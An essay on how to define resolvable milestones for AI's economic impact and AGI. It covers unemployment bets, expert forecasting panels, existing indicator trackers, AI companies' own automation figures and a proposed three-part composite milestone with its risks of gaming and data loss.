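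In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, a warning that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, set beside much milder estimates. Nobody could settle a bet on it as it stands, because "could" fits every outcome. A usable US version needs at least five details:

- *Source:* the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted monthly unemployment rate
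- *Threshold:* more than 10.0%
- *Period:* any month through December 2030
- *Revisions:* the first published figure counts, whatever happens to it later
- *Gaps:* a month without a published figure doesn't count either way

The outcome of a bet can depend on whether it uses the first published figure or the revised one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first put unemployment in October 2009 at 10.2% and later lowered it to 10.0%, so a bet on "more than 10%" would have won on the first figure and lost on the final one. Data can also be missing, as when the government shutdown left October 2025 without an unemployment rate.

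This question doesn't mention AI. Unemployment also passed 10% in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a "yes" would not show that Amodei was right. Adding "because of AI" would bring back the argument over what unemployment would have been without AI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues got around this by asking for the same forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Everyone forecast economic growth and labor force participation for 2030 and 2050, first with no assumption about AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and an ability counts only if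 AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. If they are right, AI could meet most ability-based definitions of AGI without growth ever coming near Nadella's 10%. Growth would be 1.5 percentage points above a 2% baseline, a difference that takes about six years of data to detect reliably.

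In the same scenario, experts expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half the fall due to AI. Without AI it would still drop to about 58.5%, so an aging population alone would take it below a threshold of 59%. Participation also includes people looking for work, so even mass unemployment might not lower it.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. A capability test could therefore show that AGI had arrived and still leave most of the economists' disagreement unresolved.

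### Asking experts when

Asking people to name a year is simpler, but the wording affects their answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring deployment as well as ability. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. The answers were also unstable, as the medians had been 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

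The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much tighter definition. A commercially available AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The definition fixes the professionals' performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't change over time. But the cost limit is generous enough that an AI could do the work of a $50-an-hour paralegal for $250 an hour and still meet it. Hardly any law firm would buy that AI, so AGI could exist by this definition without changing headcount.

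The question resolves when more than half of the institute's expert panel agrees that AGI exists; no dataset settles it. In spring 2026 the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it happened. Together, those answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

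One advantage of using a panel's opinion is that no statistics office can discontinue it. But forecasters then have to predict what other people will think, which is easy to confuse with predicting what will happen. Expecting 30% of panelists to call AI progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report and post after an error involving a question of this kind.

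The panel also underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay problems by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year, and AI reached this milestone in 2026. One surprise doesn't discredit a panel, but its AGI forecasts predate the Riemann proof, and some members may have changed their minds since.

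Its shorter-range questions are easier to check. In the spring survey, panelists predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measures that length by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice the 1.5 hours recorded when the survey launched. A year-end milestone of three hours, set at the launch, would have been met within three weeks.

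### What the existing indicator sets track

Several groups already publish lists of economic signs to watch. The most explicit is the Transformation Tracker in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). It follows 12 national series, including output and productivity growth, real interest rates, capital's share of income, the share of software in business assets, and electricity generation.

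The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives each series its own threshold. It fits a trend to the data up to 2019, then simulates thousands of paths the series could have taken if it had stayed around its 2010 level. An actual value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, the lab rated two series as strong, four as mild and six as neutral.

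That is more than chance would produce. If nothing had changed, each of the 12 series would have a 20% chance of counting as at least mild evidence, so on average between two and three would. But the method also counts old trends. Both of the strong series, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had been rising for a long time and kept rising. The lab deliberately counts such trends because it regards persistence as evidence, but someone looking for evidence of *AI* should discount them. The lab's overall verdict of "no decisive evidence" is a judgment and doesn't follow from a rule about how many series have to be strong.

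The lab's Canaries Dashboard updates the payroll study of young workers every month, and its Adoption Monitor collects surveys of AI use, but neither has a threshold.

*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a framework from the Economic Innovation Group, mostly lists gaps in the data and makes 11 recommendations for better data. The most valuable one for a milestone is to link firms' answers about AI to government payroll records, which would make it possible to compare hiring at firms that do and don't use AI. Those records come out about nine months late, but they cover millions of workers. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes similar gaps in current federal surveys, which often ask only yes-or-no questions about AI and don't connect the answers to what happened to the firm's workers.

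In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) picks indicators on which opposing camps would disagree. People who fear mass unemployment expect AI to become reliable soon, and skeptics don't, so Tawil would track reliability and performance on real work. Tawil would also track adoption among the earliest users, and would use wages, output and job postings to see whether AI is helping workers or replacing them.

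In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) list their indicators in the order they expect them to move: capabilities and costs, then investment and adoption, then productivity and jobs. One sign they name is a widening productivity gap between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. They report that productivity trends in both groups have so far been fairly consistent over time.

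| Indicator set | What it tracks | Threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Transformation Tracker | 12 national series | For each series, but not for the whole set |
| Stanford's Canaries Dashboard | Employment by age and exposure to AI | No |
| Economic Innovation Group | Gaps in federal data | No |
| Carnegie | Capability, early adoption, help or replacement | No |
| Federal Reserve staff | Capability, investment, adoption, productivity, jobs | No, but it names signs of a shift |

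### AI companies as an advance signal

The companies that build AI are its earliest adopters. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February.

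Code is easy to count but a poor measure of work, because speed can rise much more than value, as it did in METR's survey. The research share is closer to what matters, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a new model could change the figure just by grading differently.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider once AI automates more than 50% of AI research. If Claude's share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in early 2027. However, "led under human supervision" may not mean the same as "automated", and somebody should decide which one counts before the share reaches 50%.

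None of these figures shows whether an AI company needs fewer people. Suppose a company's 1,000 engineers write all its code, and two years later it has 2,000 engineers who direct and review AI that writes 90% of the code. Headcount has doubled because a fast-growing company can use cheap code to do more.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a milestone that avoids this problem. An "Automated Coder" exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This could become true while the company is still hiring. Nobody can observe this preference directly, but a company could compare how much work gets done when its AI is down for a day with how much gets done when most of its engineers are on holiday.

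AI companies are also a poor guide to hospitals or schools. Engineers at AI companies know the models unusually well and can use them first. Much of their work is code, which a computer can test, and they don't need a regulator's permission to change how they write it. The same pattern in an industry without these advantages would be a stronger warning.

Freelance work may be one of the next places to look, because a business can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. Goldschlag cites Stevens's study of Ramp payment data, which found that businesses that relied more on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. New companies are another place to look, since they have no old procedures to replace. Tawil describes an experiment in which startups randomly chosen for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Goldschlag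 wants the government to regularly publish a count of likely AI startups, based on their applications for tax numbers.

### A composite milestone

The milestone below is only an example. It is meant to identify when AI can do most non-physical work, people use it for much of what they do, and employers need fewer people as a result.

| Part | Source | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on real work | A new yearly test by an independent evaluator, with 300 unpublished projects from 40 non-physical occupations, each a week's work for a professional | Blind graders rate AI's work at least as good as the professional's on 80% of projects, at no higher cost | When the evaluator publishes the result |
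| Depth of use | Real-Time Population Survey | People use generative AI in 25% of all work hours, averaged over four quarters | When the researchers publish the fourth quarter |
| Employment | Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of over 65,000 US households | At ages 25 to 54, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI is 10% lower, relative to the least exposed fifth, than in 2017–2019, and has also fallen in absolute terms | When the government publishes the last month of a 12-month average |

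The milestone is reached on the date its last part is met. Once a part is met, it stays met. The milestone lapses at the end of 2040.

The capability test resembles GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Tawil reports that expert graders rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83% of a 220-task subset. That model came out in March 2026, and US unemployment was still 4.0% in November. An 80% threshold on seven-hour tasks is therefore too easy for a milestone about jobs. Week-long projects are closer to employment, though much shorter than Mann's trial of several months.

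The measure of depth of use is the share of work hours spent using AI, which was 5.7% in August 2025. It would reach 25% around the end of 2028 if it kept growing at its earlier pace. The share can fall again if employers dismiss the people who use AI most, so each part of the milestone has to stay met after it is first reached.

*Employment.* The household survey is public and goes back well before the pandemic. But Goldschlag points out that it is too small to follow 22-to-25-year-olds in particular occupations, so the milestone leaves out the group in which the payroll gap first appeared. The milestone requires an absolute fall as well as a gap because a building boom could widen the gap by adding construction jobs. Since education made such a difference in the payroll data, the 10% gap should hold with and without a control for it.

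A threshold of 5% would be too low. In Stanford's payroll sample, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations since November 2022 and by 2.0% in the least exposed. If those rates continue, the gap will reach 5% in about six years and 10% in about twelve. However, the most exposed fifth of occupations holds 38% of the jobs in that sample. If the share is similar among the roughly 105 million Americans aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, a 10% gap means about 4 million jobs, so this indicator can confirm a change but gives little warning of one.

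Requiring all three parts makes false alarms rare and misses more likely. Suppose each part has a 20% chance of a false alarm over the period and a 70% chance of detecting a real change in time, and that the parts are independent:

| Parts required | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 49% | 97% |
| Any two | 10% | 78% |
| All three | 1% | 34% |

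Requiring two of the three indicators looks like the best compromise, though it would be safer if one of the two had to be the capability test. Adoption and headcount aren't independent, because a recession could push firms toward AI and cut jobs at the same time, but a recession can't make a model better at its work.

#### Gaming

Developers could pass the capability test through repeated attempts. On a test of 300 projects, a model that truly matches professionals on 78% of them has about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least 80%. If ten such models each took an independent version of the test, the chance that at least one would pass is about 90%. The evaluator should therefore require a second pass on new projects and publish every attempt. A company can also delay the milestone by keeping its best model away from the test.

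The employment part is harder to manipulate, but changes in job titles can distort it. If software developers start calling themselves "AI supervisors", they may appear in the survey under another occupation even though they still have their jobs.

#### Changed definitions

The parties should fix the exposure scores at the start, because new scores would sort occupations differently. They should also agree then on how to match old occupation codes to new ones, because statisticians revise the list of occupations from time to time.

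Even a project's name can change quickly. Stanford's tracker measured "takeoff" in June 2026, according to the original version of its research note, and "transformation" by July. The lab defined both terms as explosive growth driven by AI, so the change did little harm, but a contract that referred to "evidence of takeoff" would already have needed legal interpretation. The Census Bureau's rewording of its AI question did far more harm.

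The depth measure could become less accurate even if its wording never changes. Goldschlag warns that workers may not notice AI inside specialized software. As AI becomes part of every program, people may report using it less even if they aren't. Brookings has proposed an index that would combine surveys with AI providers' own usage records. This would capture some of the use that workers don't notice, as well as agents that work unsupervised. Providers would need outside audits, since they benefit from high figures.

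#### Discontinued data

Three economists run the Real-Time Population Survey, and it could end if they lose funding or interest. As Goldschlag notes, private data are no safer, because a company can stop publishing statistics whenever doing so no longer benefits it.

A data series can also stop being useful while it is still being published. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its dashboard follows firms with five years of payroll history and moves that window forward each month. After October 2027, the window will no longer include November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The lab also plans to expand and reweight the sample. Anyone who had tied a milestone to a November 2022 baseline would need an archived copy of the old series and a rule for joining it to the new one.

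Each part of the composite should therefore have a named replacement. For depth of use, the replacement could be the AI questions that Goldschlag wants the government to add to its household survey, once both surveys have run side by side for a year. If no replacement exists, a panel chosen in advance could vote on whether that part has been met. The vote would have the usual weaknesses of expert opinion, but the panel would judge one narrow question instead of whether AGI exists.
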